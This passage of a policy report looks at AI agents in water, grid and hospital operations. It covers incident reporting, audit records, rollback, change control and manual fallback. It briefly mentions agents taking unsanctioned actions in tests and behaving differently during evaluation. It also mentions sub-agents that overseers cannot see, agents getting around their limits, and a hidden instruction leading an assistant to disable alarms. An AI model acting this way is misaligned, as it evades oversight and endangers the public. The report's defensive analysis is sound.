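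An operator can test its records with little effort by picking a random action an agent took three months ago, giving the records to an engineer from another department, and asking what the agent read, what it changed and who approved the change. If the engineer can't answer within a day, an inspector probably couldn't either.

### When operators must report an incident

Most of the cyber reporting rules were written with attacks in mind, but some of their definitions also cover accidents.

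| Rule | Deadline | Is an agent's mistake reportable if there was no attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report one month later | Probably, if the effects are severe |
| NERC CIP-008 | One hour; end of the next day for an attempt | Not once the company has ruled out an attack |
| NERC EOP-004 | 24 hours, or end of the next business day | Yes, if enough customers lose power |
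| HIPAA breach notice | Without unreasonable delay, 60 days at most | Only if it exposes or misuses patient data |
| US drinking-water rules | End of the next business day | Yes, if chlorine entering the pipes falls below 0.2 mg/l |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (US) | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Probably not, if the agent acted within its authority |

#### NIS2

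NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that depend on network and information systems. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the operator, or considerable damage to other people. The early warning must indicate whether the operator suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which implies that an incident does not have to be an attack.

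The Hamburg utility could still argue that a bad dose was not an incident. The controller held exactly the number that an authorised agent sent, so nobody had corrupted any data, and drinking water is not a digital service. A regulator would probably reject that argument if the control system had delivered unsafe water to thousands of homes. The utility would be wise to send the early warning, especially as, under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase an operator's liability.

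The 24 hours run from when the operator becomes aware of a significant incident. If only the vendor knows that a new model has started choosing low doses, the utility may lose days in which it could have acted. CISA recommends that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and a contract should set a deadline for that disclosure.

#### The grid

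NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) defines a cyber security incident under the CIP standards as a "malicious act or suspicious event" that disrupts a grid system, or compromises one of the boundaries or access controls that protect high- and medium-impact systems, or attempts to do either. Companies report qualifying incidents to CISA and to the E-ISAC, the industry's information-sharing centre, according to Georgoulis's *Cyber Security Incidents*, prepared for the Texas regional body.

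An agent's mistake may be suspicious, though not malicious, until the company understands it. Suppose control-room operators find that an assistant with write access has disabled several alarms. A contractor's hidden instruction and a misread work order could produce the same login and commands. Only a stored copy of what the assistant read would show which happened. A company that kept no copy couldn't rule out an attack and should report the event as suspicious.

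Control Global's *Why won't NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* (2025) argues that a cyber incident need not be malicious, and that a sophisticated attacker can make an attack look like an equipment fault. The possibility of disguise is a good reason not to accept an innocent explanation too quickly. Including non-malicious incidents would make the reports more useful for learning about agents, but NERC does not define a cyber incident that way. A broad definition could also make real attacks harder to find among reports of ordinary faults.

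Companies file few reports even under the current definition. RTO Insider's *CIP-008-6* records that NERC received one qualifying report for 2025, and that companies reported three attempted intrusions in 2024. FERC had worried that an earlier threshold "may understate the true scope" of the threats, because there were no reportable incidents in 2015 or 2016, so it had NERC extend the rule to attempts. The low numbers since then don't show how often AI tools make mistakes, because companies don't have to count those.

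If a mistake causes a large power cut, the company must still report the power cut. EOP-004, one of NERC's operating standards, requires larger companies to report the loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes, whatever the cause. That would apply if the outage agent took two lines out together and blacked out a city. If a planner caught the error an hour before the work began, neither standard would require a report, although other companies with the same agent could learn just as much from it.

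#### Hospitals

HIPAA's breach rule covers any use or disclosure of patient data that the Privacy Rule does not permit, malicious or not, unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised or a narrow exception applies. If the hospital agent sends one patient's test results to another patient, the hospital must normally tell the affected patient within 60 days. It must also tell HHS within that period if the breach affects 500 or more people, but can otherwise wait until early the following year.

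If the agent renews the wrong drug and a patient is hurt, the breach rule does not apply because no data was improperly disclosed. Medicare requires hospitals to track medical errors and analyse their causes, but that work is internal. Many states require reports of certain serious errors. A federal regulator may therefore learn about a harmless message sent to the wrong person sooner than about a dangerous prescription.

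#### Water and the new US rule

Section 1433 does not require American water utilities to report cyber incidents. Under the chlorine rules, however, a utility that treats river or lake water must tell the state by the end of the next business day if the chlorine level in the water entering the pipes falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre. The report concerns the water, so it need not mention that an agent chose the dose.

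The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would add a federal duty for operators in all three sectors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The rule that CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, hospitals with at least 100 beds and many power companies. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline that Congress set for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. The reporting duty has no force until a final rule takes effect, so operators should check the rule's status and start date before they plan around it.

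The Act covers events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority". An intruder who takes over the dosing agent clearly has no such authority. An agent that picks a bad dose within its limits has the utility's authority, so its mistake probably falls outside the Act. The hardest case is an agent that gets around its limits with no attacker involved, because the utility authorised the agent but not the action.

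#### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK's current regulations give operators 72 hours to report an incident that significantly affects the continuity of an essential service. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also require an initial notice within 24 hours. Australia requires a report within 12 hours if a cyber incident has a significant impact on a critical asset, and within 72 hours for less serious effects. Australia's definition of a cyber incident depends on unauthorised access, changes or interference, which raises the same difficulty as the American Act.

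### Cost, volume and privacy

ASD's ACSC acknowledges that agents can produce large, repetitive logs in which useful information is hard to find. Storage is the smaller problem for a simple agent. If the dosing agent checks the water every five minutes, it creates 105,120 records a year. At 50 kilobytes each, they would take up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Agents that read long documents need far more space, but the operator can store each document once and refer to it in later records.

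People's time is more expensive. At one minute per record, reading all 105,120 would take 1,752 hours, or about a full-time job. A random 1% sample would take less than 18 hours. But if ten of the records contained a serious error, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

The sample can show staff what normal behaviour looks like, but the utility also needs rules for picking out unusual cases. ASD's ACSC recommends prioritising cases where a safeguard intervened or a person refused an action. The water works could review all of these and every change during a storm.

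A small utility may not manage even this. It could limit the agent to recommending doses and have a plant operator write down each one that staff accept, with the readings at the time. That record would be less complete, but it would include a handwritten entry for every change made on the agent's recommendation.

Privacy is a stronger objection in hospitals. A full record of the hospital agent's inputs would duplicate thousands of patients' notes, and its theft would be a reportable breach. The hospital could instead store a reference to the exact version of each note, with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. An investigator with permission could then open the original. This works only if the records system keeps old versions. If a nurse corrects an allergy entry and the system overwrites the old one, nobody can see what the agent read.

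Audit trails also record how employees work. The chlorine record shows how long Brandt took to approve the change, and a manager could use such times to rank staff. In Germany, a works council generally has a say in technology that can monitor employees' performance, so the Hamburg utility would have to agree with its council on how managers may use these records. They could, for instance, allow managers to use named records only to investigate incidents, and anonymous totals to judge whether approvals have become too fast.

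## Change control, rollback and manual fallback

Once the records show that the dosing agent set a bad target, the utility has to stop the agent, correct the dose and keep treating water without the agent. People often call all of this "rollback", but the word covers at least five different jobs, and an operator can finish one without having done the others.

### Five jobs with one name

| Job | At the water works | What it may leave behind |
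|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | The agent makes no new decisions | The last chlorine target, still in the controller |
| Cancelling pending tasks | Staff delete a change that the agent scheduled for 3 a.m. | Changes that have already gone through |
| Restoring settings | A plant operator returns the target from 0.8 to 1.2 | An agent that may lower it again |
| Reverting the agent | The utility goes back to last month's model, instructions and tools | Whatever the newer version changed |
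| Undoing the effect | Crews flush badly dosed water out of the pipes | Water that people have already drunk |

Strictly, rollback means only returning software, settings or an agent's version to an earlier state known to be good.

Before staff can safely stop an agent, the operator has to decide what the equipment will do next. A controller left without its agent keeps using the last target it received, and that target may be why staff stopped the agent. ASD's ACSC recommends fail-safe defaults. For example, the pump's controller could automatically switch to a cautious target of 1.2 when the agent stops sending targets. A hospital has no such default for beds, so someone has to take over managing them.

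Containing an agent can take time, even for specialists. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In an hour, the dosing agent could move its target by only 0.1, but the hospital agent could renew dozens of prescriptions.

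Pending tasks are easy to forget when stopping an agent. In *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 column in Water Online, Gleb Tsipursky argues that they must be stopped too. Suppose the hospital agent has queued 60 renewals for the pharmacy system to send at six o'clock. If staff stop the agent at ten to six, the pharmacy system will still send all 60. Agents can also start sub-agents, each of which may have tasks of its own, and ASD's ACSC warns that the people in charge cannot always see these sub-agents.

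A thorough stop procedure would therefore cancel the agent's passes, block its account and freeze every queue it can write to. A clinician would then sort the 60 renewals, because deleting them all could leave someone without epilepsy medicine. The hospital can test the procedure by placing a dummy task in each queue, stopping the agent and checking that none runs.

Restoring old settings can also erase valid work. If the transmission company restores Monday's copy of the outage calendar, it loses every entry its planners made on Tuesday. A safer method is to record the old value with each change and reverse only the agent's changes. Even then, a planner may have booked a repair on line B because the agent had moved the one on line A, so someone has to check what depended on each entry being reversed.

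To revert an agent, the operator needs the earlier model, instructions, tool list and permissions together, and usually the earlier memory. If a faulty version stored a note that "analyser 2 reads high" and the operator leaves the memory unchanged, the older version will read that note and may act on it. The operator cannot revert to a model that the vendor has withdrawn.

### Water that has already left the works

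Suppose the dosing agent sets the chlorine too low and a plant operator corrects it after ten minutes. In this invented example, the treated water enters a main at 0.5 metres a second:

0.5 m/s × 600 s = 300 m

The correction affects only water that enters the main afterwards. The first of the badly dosed water is already 300 metres away, and a pipe 60 centimetres across would hold about 85,000 litres of it. After an hour, it would have travelled 1.8 kilometres.

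An action is reversible only if staff can detect and correct a mistake before it does harm. If a treatment works releases unsafe water, crews can close valves, flush the water out through hydrants and warn customers, but they cannot retrieve what people have drunk. A storage tank between the works and the first customer would give staff much more time to respond. If water spends two hours in the tank, an analyser that detects the mistake within ten minutes leaves time to hold the water back, but a laboratory test every four hours might detect it too late.

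On the grid, undoing a step may be more dangerous than leaving it alone. If a faulty switching list leads a control-room operator to de-energize the wrong line, closing the breaker again restores supply but could endanger a crew that may have since started work on the line. Software should therefore never reverse such a step automatically. A hospital can cancel a wrong prescription renewal until the patient takes the first tablet, after which a clinician can only treat the effects.

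ASD's ACSC advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency while agents may still behave unexpectedly. An operator that follows this advice should judge reversibility by whether the effects on water, power or patients can be reversed, rather than by whether the software has an "undo" button.

### What operators must be able to restore

The main change-control rule for the US grid is CIP-010. The version in force, CIP-010-4, requires a company to keep a baseline for each high- and medium-impact system, listing its operating system or firmware, installed commercial and custom software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorise any change that departs from the baseline and check afterwards that the change has not weakened certain security controls. For high-impact systems, the company must also test the change beforehand.

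CIP-009 requires companies to have plans for restoring these systems, with named roles and backups of the information needed for recovery. EOP-008, the operating standard on the loss of a control centre, requires companies to show that their backup arrangements work.

| Duty | What it requires | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010-4 | Baseline, authorised changes | Before each change to a high-impact system; check for unauthorised changes every 35 days |
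| CIP-009 | Recovery plan and backups | Every 15 months for high-impact systems and medium-impact control centres, on paper if the company prefers; a full exercise every 36 months for high impact |
| EOP-008 | Plan for losing a control centre | Every year, with at least two hours on the backup |
| HIPAA | Contingency plan for patient data | "Periodic", and addressable |
| Medicare conditions | Emergency plan for the hospital | Two exercises a year |
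| Section 1433 | Emergency response plan for water | None; review every five years |
| NIS2 | Business continuity, backups, disaster recovery and crisis management | No set interval |

None of these tests has to involve an agent. A grid company can meet CIP-009 by rehearsing the loss of a server, but an agent can make bad decisions while its server works normally. Staff would then need to notice the problem before they turned to the recovery plan. CISA recommends adding AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to existing safety and incident procedures.

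HHS (2018) describes the emergency-mode plan in HIPAA's contingency rule as a way to maintain the critical functions that protect the security of health data, so a hospital could comply and still have no plan for assigning beds without its agent. The rule's text, as reproduced in TIBCO's *164.308(a)(7) Contingency Plan*, requires procedures to back up and restore data but makes "periodic testing and revision" addressable. The Medicare conditions are a better basis for a bed-assignment drill because they concern the running of the hospital.

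Section 1433 requires a utility's emergency plan to include procedures and equipment for responding to malevolent acts and natural hazards, which leaves out a vendor's faulty update. A sensible utility would plan for one anyway, since staff would take nearly the same steps if an intruder had hijacked the agent.

NIS2 lets the Hamburg utility choose its own tests, but the utility must have procedures for judging whether its measures work. It would struggle to judge a continuity plan it had never tried. The 2024 EU regulation for cloud providers and other digital companies requires them to test such plans at planned intervals, which is again useful evidence of the state of the art.

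No rule in the table expressly requires an operator to be able to revert an agent to an earlier version. The rules rarely imply such a requirement either, because the operator can usually meet its duty by switching the agent off and running the service another way. As a result, version rollback is only a recommended practice, and the operator's compliance may depend entirely on its manual fallback.

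### A model update that leaves the baseline unchanged

Suppose a transmission company uses an assistant that ranks alarms in its main control centre. The assistant's scaffolding runs on a high-impact server, and the model runs on the vendor's computers. In January the company tests the assistant, authorises it and records the server's baseline.

On 3 March the vendor replaces the model but keeps the same product name and network address. During a storm, the assistant used to put a transformer's temperature alarm second on the list, and now it puts it fifteenth. Two weeks later, the company's 35-day check finds no change because the operating system, software, ports and patches all match the baseline.

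Keirsten Brager describes this problem in Ampyx Cyber's article. A feature that a vendor activates in existing software can bypass the utility's change process in the same way.

If the same model ran on the company's own server, the update would probably count as a new version of installed software, and someone would have to authorise it. The control-room operator would face the same risk either way. CIP-010-4 treats the two cases differently because its drafters were thinking of devices that a company owns and can inspect.

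FERC staff have doubts about cloud services, so a hosted model this close to grid operations might break other CIP rules. But CIP-010 does not apply to the assistant's server if it is outside both the 15-minute definition and any protected network.

#### The next version of CIP-010

In March 2026 FERC approved NERC's *CIP-010-5*, which moves away from its predecessor's baselines. NERC had argued that baselines suit virtual machines badly because these machines are no longer installed on specific servers. Under the new standard, a company must authorise any change that alters the behaviour of a security control required by CIP-005 or CIP-007, such as a firewall rule, a login method or a logging setting. The company defines which changes qualify.

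Behaviour is a better trigger for change control than a list of installed software, but CIP-010-5 is about the behaviour of security controls. A model update that makes an alarm assistant rank alarms badly would not count, because it doesn't change any firewall or password. An update would count if the agent managed firewall rules and the new model managed them differently. NERC gives a software update as an example of a change that may count, which helps when the model runs on the company's own machine but probably not when it runs on the vendor's.

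Under the new version, a company must verify that the affected controls still work after an authorised change. One example of acceptable evidence is a record that the company reversed the change.

Compliance with the revised standards becomes mandatory in 2028, according to the *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that audit grid companies. US companies may switch early, on one of three dates, if they notify their regional body. Ontario also applies NERC standards, and *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) from IESO, the province's grid operator, lists 1 July 2028 for both CIP-010-5 and the new CIP-009.

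### Does a new prompt, tool or permission count?

An agent can change without a new model, for example when somebody edits its standing instructions (often called the prompt) or gives it another tool. The table below is one reading of how the two versions of CIP-010 apply to an agent on a covered server, and a company's auditors might disagree with parts of it.

| Change | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 |
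|---|---|---|
| New model on the company's server | Probably counts as new software | Counts if it alters a security control |
| New model at the vendor | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |
| New prompt | Doubtful, unless the company treats it as custom software | Only if it alters a security control |
| New tool | Counts if it adds software or opens a port | Counts if it affects network access or another security control |
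| Wider permission in an outside calendar | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |

Changing one phrase in an agent's prompt can matter more than a routine patch that needs a signature. For example, if an engineer changes "keep disinfection adequate with the least chlorine" to "keep disinfection adequate at the lowest cost", the agent may start running the pumps at night to save electricity, and may choose different doses as a result.

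Other duties cover more of these changes, but less precisely. HIPAA requires a hospital to re-evaluate its safeguards when operational changes affect the security of patient data, which would include giving the agent a tool to read another department's notes. That rule applies less clearly to a new model that renews the wrong drugs but exposes no data. NIS2 requires a utility to take measures against risks to the systems it uses, whoever hosts them. The Hamburg utility therefore has an implied duty to control any change that could make its agent choose a dangerous dose, unless a safeguard outside the agent would stop that dose.

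After the 2026 federal audits, Brager proposed in Ampyx Cyber that utilities also reopen their approval when a model version, a human approval point or a vendor-managed feature changes. For a new model, the utility would keep a record of the model's exact identifier, release notes, test results and the decision on whether to roll back.

### Fixed versions, notice and repeat tests

The obvious remedy is to keep using the same version of the model. Many vendors let customers choose a dated version instead of the newest one. The company in the alarm example would then have kept the model it tested in January until it chose to switch.

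Vendors retire old models to save money and computing capacity, so an operator cannot stay on a fixed version indefinitely. An old version may also have a weakness that attackers have learned to exploit. The vendor can still change the software around the model, such as a filter that blocks some of its answers. Staying on a fixed version therefore gives the operator time to test the next one, but the operator still needs to test it.

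The operator can use that time only if it knows a change is coming. A contract could require the vendor to give 60 days' notice of a new model, keep the old one running for 90 days after the switch and let the operator move back during that period. The contract should cover new features too. The grid standards help little here. CIP-013, the supply chain standard, covers vendors' notices of security incidents and known vulnerabilities, but not of changes in how a model behaves.

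A small water utility may have to accept a vendor's standard terms, even if they allow updates without notice. It can still limit the agent to recommending doses, or rely on a gateway that rejects dangerous doses. It could also ask the agent the same 20 questions every morning and look for a sudden change in the answers.

That sort of check can pick up changes that have little to do with ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) initially reported that GPT-4's success at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Critics pointed out that all the test numbers were prime, and that the newer version had mostly switched its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime". The models are long out of date, but an operator's agent could likewise start resolving doubtful cases the opposite way after a change of model, without becoming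 less capable.

#### How much testing is enough?

CISA recommends testing AI first on purpose-built test equipment, then on more realistic non-production systems, and only then in service. For the dosing agent, the utility could replay 100 difficult days from its records, including days with storms or failed sensors, and compare the new version's doses with those its engineers consider safe.

A hundred cases may not be enough. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 1% of such cases and the new one in 3%. The chance that the new version makes no more than one error in 100 is:

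0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.19

So a version three times as bad would have nearly a one-in-five chance of doing as well as the old one normally does. The utility could replay more days, or run each day several times, since the same input may produce different answers. But repeating one storm doesn't test how the agent handles other kinds.

ASD's ACSC adds that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. That is a good reason to run the new version on live readings for a few weeks after the replay, without letting it change the dose. Engineers can compare its proposals with the old version's actions, then give the new version control at one site before the rest. The agencies recommend widening an agent's autonomy in stages and narrowing it again after failures.

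These tests go well beyond what CIP-010 requires. Even for a high-impact system, the mandatory test concerns security controls such as passwords and ports, so a company could pass it with an assistant that ranks alarms in the wrong order.

### Running the service without the agent

Manual fallback means running the service by hand or with conventional automation while the agent is off. CISA recommends such a failsafe for every process that uses AI. It should be a separate duty because an operator may need it when there is nothing to roll back, for example if the vendor has gone out of business or the internet connection has failed.

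For an agent, manual fallback is an implied requirement wherever the service would otherwise stop or become unsafe. Some existing rules already provide for fallback. EOP-008 requires grid companies to practise with their backup arrangements. Under federal drinking-water rules, if the chlorine analyser fails at a larger works that treats river or lake water, staff may instead test samples by hand every four hours for up to five working days.

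#### Evidence from hospitals and utilities

Hospitals have the most experience of losing software they depend on. After a ransomware attack in May 2024, staff at Ascension, which ran about 140 US hospitals, worked on paper for weeks. Some told KFF Health News about delayed test results and medication errors. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

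A written plan does not guarantee that staff will know what to do. In an older survey by HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, almost all hospitals said they had a written plan for losing access to their electronic records. About two-thirds said their plan covered all four HIPAA items in the survey, including testing. Larsen and colleagues (2018) found that in 46% of 76 safety reports about record-system downtime, staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow the one they had. People file such reports when something goes wrong, so that figure probably overstates how often procedures fail.

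Losing a bed-assignment agent is much less serious than losing every patient record, because staff could still see who was in which bed unless the agent's failure had also disabled the records system.

Utilities have generally coped well with manual operation for short periods. Arkansas City, a Kansas town of about 12,000 people, ran its water treatment works by hand after a cyberattack in September 2024 and reported no interruption to supply. Staff at Aliquippa switched to manual control after attackers took over their booster station in 2023. When attackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, crews drove to substations, closed breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours.

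In all three cases, the staff already knew how to do the work manually. Staff at Arkansas City had not spent the previous five years letting an agent choose the doses, so these successes are weak evidence of how well manual fallback would work at a plant that had.

#### How quickly people lose the skill

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. Before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in procedures done without the AI. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload might explain part of the fall, but the doctors were experienced and the two periods were only months apart.

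Airline pilots who rely on automation seem to lose some skills faster than others. In a 2014 simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that these pilots could still handle the aircraft well but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next. A plant operator may likewise remember how to turn a valve but be slow to work out the right dose for cold, cloudy water.

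Drills should therefore require operators to make decisions. A water works with five plant operators could have each of them choose the doses for one shift a month with the agent off. At three shifts a day, that is five of about 90 shifts a month, so the utility would keep most of the agent's savings. Some of these shifts should fall in bad weather, real or simulated, because operators learn little about handling storms on calm days.

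#### Enough people to take over

Manual fallback requires enough skilled staff on duty. Suppose the hospital agent normally assigns 40 beds between five and nine in the evening, and a person working by telephone needs 12 minutes for each. That is eight hours of work in four hours, so the hospital needs two people who can drop what they are doing. If it has cut its bed managers from three to one because the agent works well, its emergency plan is probably out of date.

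For some uses, spare staff and regular drills use up much of what the agent saves, which is a fair reason not to adopt one. A cheaper fallback is to let conventional automation take over first. The pump's controller can hold a fixed target on its own, so one plant operator may be enough to check samples and adjust the target a few times a day.

#### When to switch

CISA recommends setting thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls below a set level. It is better to choose them in advance, since tired staff at two in the morning may give a familiar agent one more chance. The dosing agent might hand over to the controller's fixed target if:

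- two chlorine analysers differ by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre for ten minutes
- the water is colder or cloudier than in any of the agent's tests
- the gateway rejects three of the agent's proposals in an hour
- the model's identifier differs from the one the utility approved
- the connection to the vendor fails for 15 minutes.

Equipment outside the agent should check these conditions, because a faulty agent may not detect its own fault. The numbers are invented, and a real works would have to adjust them. If they are too strict, the system will switch back and forth several times a night, and staff may start to ignore the alarm. The agent should stay off until a named person has found the cause and approved its return.

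The controller's fixed target must be safe in the conditions that triggered the switch, often a storm. The utility would probably choose a fairly high target and accept that customers may taste the chlorine until the agent or a plant operator can lower it.

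## Whether the existing duties are enough

When a power company segments its network, vets the people who log in and rehearses the loss of its control centre, it is following rules that predate AI agents. It could reasonably ask why agents need separate rules, and trade bodies have asked governments much the same question.

### The case for relying on existing duties

Set out in steps, the argument is:

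1. An AI agent is an IT system.
2. Operators already have duties to protect their IT and keep their service running.
3. Those duties apply whatever technology an operator chooses.
4. Regulators can enforce them.
5. So governments need not add a duty for agents.

Official advice supports much of this. ASD's ACSC tells organisations to handle AI security within established cybersecurity frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". Agents run on ordinary hardware and communicate over ordinary networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT, and organisations can use proven methods to protect them. However, this advice is for organisations, and the agencies do not argue that legislators should leave the law unchanged.

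The grid standards also fit the argument better than their reputation suggests. FERC calls them "results-based" because they specify no technology and leave each company to decide how best to comply. For example, CIP-007 sets how often a company must check for security patches, but the company chooses which software to use for the check.

Hospitals have made the case most openly. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025) is a letter to the White House science office on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations. In a summary of the letter, the association (2025) urges the government to align AI policy with existing frameworks, so that hospitals do not face redundant rules, and to remove barriers such as fragmented privacy laws. The American Hospital Association (2026) repeated the request to HHS in February.

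The same letter calls for clinicians to take part in decisions that affect care, and for consistent standards for outside vendors. Either might require a new rule, so the hospitals' position is closer to opposing duplicate duties than to opposing all new ones.

Another advantage of a general duty, which the trade bodies tend not to mention, is that it applies whether or not a system counts as AI. An operator therefore cannot avoid the duty by calling its agent "advanced automation". A hospital with one security officer also avoids running two compliance programmes for the same server.

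### Agents as IT systems

An agent is an IT system, but that alone does not show that the existing duties are enough. ASD's ACSC warns that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that failures can come from the way components interact. In one of its examples, agents for planning, retrieval and execution keep passing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of computing power. Some of them then produce false output, which the others accept as true, so no single bug explains the failure.

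A security review that looks for weak components one at a time could miss this. The agencies recommend adding System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, and then ask how each command could cause harm. For the dosing agent's command to raise the chlorine target, they would ask:

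- What if the command never comes? A storm arrives, but a faulty sensor hides it from the agent.
- What if it comes when it should not? The agent allows for a weak batch of chlorine solution that the supplier never delivered.
- What if it comes too late? The change needs approval, and the plant operator is out at a pumping station.
- What if its effect lasts too long? The target stays high for days after the water has cleared.

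In the third case, the safeguard causes the delay. A security audit might find nothing wrong in any of the four cases, because nobody has broken in. An operator can do this analysis under its existing duties, and a good operator would, but most of those duties do not clearly require it.

### Operators and equipment outside the rules

The claim that operators already have the relevant duties is weakest for small operators and for companies that work on other people's equipment.

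#### The grid

NERC's board asked its staff for a plan to ensure that the CIP standards give adequate baseline protection as risks change. In the resulting roadmap of January 2026, NERC concludes that most of the OT used for generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the standards' medium- and high-impact tiers. The strictest protections cover a smaller share of grid assets than they did ten years ago, and the share is still shrinking. The American Public Power Association reported that Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, called this a security risk.

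The main reason is that the grid now relies on many small power stations as well as a few large ones. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to the grid's alternating current. NERC has recently begun to register some smaller inverter-based plants as "Category 2", but they fall below the threshold for the CIP standards. In one of NERC's scenarios, a coordinated attack spreads from one such plant to the next and shuts down their inverters.

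Many plants also depend on companies that NERC does not register. Manufacturers and service firms monitor, maintain or control generators remotely, and NERC believes that nearly all new generation may allow some remote access. These connections often lack multi-factor authentication when an unregistered firm manages them. If a turbine manufacturer's AI agent adjusted the output of many wind farms, NERC could hold the farms' registered owners to whatever standards apply to each site, but it could not audit the manufacturer.

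Low-impact systems must still meet the basic rules in CIP-003, so the finding does not mean that most of the grid is unprotected. The largest control centres, where a single mistake could do the most damage, remain in the top tier. The number of devices is also a poor measure of risk. A thousand small controllers may matter less than one control room, though they matter much more if the same agent can command all of them.

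#### Water, hospitals and vendors

Section 1433 covers only community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. This leaves out roughly four in five of the 50,000 or so systems in the United States, although the excluded systems together serve fewer than one American in ten. Similarly, in Europe, a village waterworks with a dozen staff normally falls below the NIS2 threshold.

In hospitals, the gap is in building equipment that holds no patient data and so falls outside HIPAA. Medicare requires hospitals to follow a national safety code for health facilities, which covers equipment such as emergency power and medical gas. But when Medicare adopted the 2012 edition of that code, it left out the chapters on information technology and security. The rules for an agent that manages air pressure in isolation rooms would therefore mainly cover the air, with little on who may give the agent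 instructions.

| Equipment or company | Duty that does not cover it | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Low-impact grid systems | Most CIP standards | CIP-003 and NERC's operating standards |
| Category 2 solar, wind and battery plants | CIP standards | Some of NERC's other standards; connection agreements |
| Unregistered firms with remote access to generators | NERC standards | Contracts with the plant's owner |
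| US water systems serving 3,300 people or fewer | Section 1433 | Drinking-water limits; state rules |
| Hospital ventilation and alarms | HIPAA, if they hold no patient data | Medicare's building and emergency conditions |
| AI vendors in the United States | Most operators' duties | Contracts; HIPAA, if they handle patient data |

Contracts fill some of these gaps, but only where the customer can bargain.

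### When the agent has every right to act

Suppose the dosing agent leaves the chlorine target at 0.8 while a storm brings in cold, cloudy water. The water is unsafe even though every security control has worked. The agent has signed in with its own certificate, can write only to the value it is supposed to control, and has stayed within its limits. The network monitor shows normal traffic.

Security duties mainly concern intruders and lost systems, though their scope can be wider. FERC's order on CIP-002-8 (2026) describes ranking grid systems by the harm that their "loss, compromise, or misuse" could cause, and misuse might well include an agent's mistake. But the ranking only determines which controls a system must have. Those are mostly logins, patches, network boundaries and the like, none of which stops an authorised agent.

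NERC's list of risks has the same emphasis. Its entry on AI concerns attackers who corrupt a model's training data, and its example is a voltage system that then adjusts transformers back and forth until customers lose power. The entry on insiders is closer to the problem of an agent that misjudges a dose, because it includes people who cause harm by accident, such as an employee who sends a sensitive document to the wrong address. Companies train and supervise employees to prevent accidents, but the rules on training and vetting apply to people, not to AI agents.

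The cause of a dangerous change at a water plant may matter little to the people drinking the water. In February 2021 a plant operator in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, jump to more than 100 times its normal level, and immediately changed it back. Officials blamed a hacker, but the FBI later said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, and a former city manager said an employee had probably done it by mistake. No AI was involved. A security rule would apply very differently to a hack and a mistake, but a limit on what the water may contain applies to both.

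#### Duties that apply whatever the cause

The best argument for the existing rules is that their duties apply whether an intruder, an employee or an agent made the mistake. Transmission companies must keep the grid reliable, water utilities must keep chlorine within legal limits, and clinicians owe their patients competent care. A hospital cannot defend a negligence claim by pointing out that its software chose the drug.

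Another advantage of such duties is that an engineer who knows the plant can choose between a second analyser, a tighter limit and an agent that only makes recommendations, and the utility is responsible for the result. A detailed rule about agents might force every plant to adopt the same safeguard, even where another would work better.

These duties have two weaknesses, however. First, the operator may learn of a breach too late. Larger US water systems that treat river or lake water must continuously measure the chlorine entering the pipes, but a system that serves 500 people or fewer may take one sample a day. If its AI agent lowers the chlorine dose just after the morning sample, people could drink the water for almost 24 hours before anyone is required to test the chlorine again.

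Rare mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose a dosing agent makes a dangerous error once every three years on average, at random times. The chance that a utility sees no such error in its first year is:

e^(−1/3) ≈ 0.72

After a year without a dangerous error, a careful manager could reasonably conclude that the agent was safe. If 30 utilities used the same agent, they would together see about ten dangerous errors a year, and at least one utility would almost certainly discover the problem. But the limit on chlorine does not require that utility to warn the other 29. Each operator has a strong reason to prevent the harm but, on its own, very little information about how likely it is.

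### Tests on simulated operations

Operators could reduce their dependence on experience by testing agents in simulations first. Most of the published tests come from medicine.

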